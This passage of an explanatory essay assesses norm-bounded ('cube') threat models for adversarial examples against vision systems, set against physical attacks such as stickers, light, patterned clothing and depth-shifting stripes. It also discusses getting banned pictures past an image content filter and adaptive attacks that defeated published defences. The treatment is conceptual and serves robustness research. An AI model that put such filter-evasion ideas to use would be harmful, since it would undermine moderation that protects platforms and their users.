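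The researchers ran the vehicle tests at a controlled facility. In the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, says the effect can also occur naturally, for example from stripes on a fence.

The statement adds that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough. An earlier study, *DepthVanish* (2025), had less success with small patterns. Repeating a pattern alone inside a patch barely changed the estimated distance, which was 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7. The size of the effect evidently depends on the pattern and the system.

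The cube is a poor model of this attack because it excludes black and white stripes, which change pixels by most of their range. Applied to a stereo pair, it would also allow independent changes to the left and right images, which nobody can make by putting a pattern on an object.

The table gives a set that would contain each kind of attack.

| Attack | Carried out by | A set that would contain it |
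|---|---|---|
| Altered advertisements and phishing pages | Criminals | Crops, rotations, blur, noise and coverings that leave the content recognisable |
| Masks, wigs and other people's pictures | Criminals | Any image that could pass as a face, with no original |
| Stickers and patches | Researchers | Any printable change within a limited region |
| Reflected or flickering light | Researchers | Changes in brightness and colour that a real light could produce |
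| Patterned clothing and car wraps | Researchers | Any texture on the surface of the person or car |
| Repeating patterns that shift distances | Researchers | Repeating textures on a surface, seen consistently by both lenses |

### Attackers who fit the cube

The cube suits an attacker who controls every stored value in a file and needs the picture to look unchanged. People who protect their own photographs come close to this. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* describes changes to pictures of a face that are meant to stop an image generator from learning to imitate it, and the owner wants the pictures to look the same to other people. Because the target is an image generator, the example supports the cube as a set of changes more than it supports using the cube to test classifiers.

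Someone who uploads banned pictures to a site with a content filter controls every pixel value and doesn't need to hide the changes. The L-infinity cube therefore covers only a small part of what this attacker can do. But the attacker can make any change in the cube that an image file can store, so a failure inside the cube is a real weakness in the filter. The attack by Croce and colleagues on a filter for explicit images is a laboratory example.

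### The cube as a minimum test

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye, Goodfellow, Mądry and colleagues (2019) accept that norm-bounded threat models are "highly limited" and match real threats imperfectly. They defend these threat models partly because they are precise enough for an experiment to disprove a claim of robustness. They also argue that a classifier that fails inside a norm ball will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models.

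This argument is sound for an attacker who uploads files, although finding a harmful change may require knowledge of the model or many attempts. It is weaker for stickers and light, because an attacker who can't set individual pixels may be unable to exploit a failure inside the cube. Most of the stickers didn't work on the cars that Wang and colleagues tested, but the cars' networks might well fail against someone who could alter the camera's pixels directly.

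Passing the minimum test has also proved hard. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they examined from leading conferences, using only the kinds of change that each defence claimed to withstand. The accuracy of one CIFAR-10 model fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. A defence that fails on the small problem it was designed for is unlikely to be a good basis for solving larger ones. But even success on the small problem may not carry over, as Gilmer and colleagues point out and the weak L1 results of cube-trained networks confirm.

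Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and NIST classifies attacks in much the same way. For a content filter, a researcher might state that the attacker wants the filter to pass a banned picture, can submit any file, learns only whether the filter accepts it, and must keep the picture recognisable. This description does not imply any particular norm or budget, so anyone who tests the filter with the cube should say that the cube stands in for a larger set.

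Goodfellow, who was also an author of the 2018 critique, disagreed there with part of its argument. The critique suggests that a model with more errors on ordinary images is easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that attackers care about how easily they can find and repeat an error, and that developers should weigh accuracy with and without an attacker by how often they expect attacks. On CIFAR-10, the network of Mądry and colleagues gives up about 7.5 points of clean accuracy compared with the ordinary one and gains 44 points under attack. If all errors are equally costly, it is the better choice only when attackers alter more than

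$$\frac{7.5}{7.5+44}\approx 15\%$$

of the images, and do so inside the cube. On the sites that Yuan and colleagues searched, they found about one altered advertisement per 930 images, and the alterations were of other kinds. Missing a banned picture may cost a website far more than mislabelling a harmless one, though, which would lower the threshold.

### Reasons apart from security

The cube may be useful even if no attacker uses it. One reason Carlini and colleagues give for studying robustness, apart from defending against attackers, is to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but a deliberate search might find it. This is a reason to search for worst cases in general, not specifically within the cube. A developer worried about fog or camera tilt would do better to search over those changes.

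The other reason to test robustness is to measure how far models fall short of people, since small changes that hardly affect people can lower a model's accuracy to chance. The cube is better suited to this purpose, which requires only changes that people handle easily and models don't. The budget must again be small enough to preserve the true label.

Gilmer and colleagues do not object to research on small perturbations. They write that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended norm-bounded examples as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would generalise. They would like researchers to present this work as a contribution to machine learning, and to claim a security benefit only when they can name a system and an attacker.
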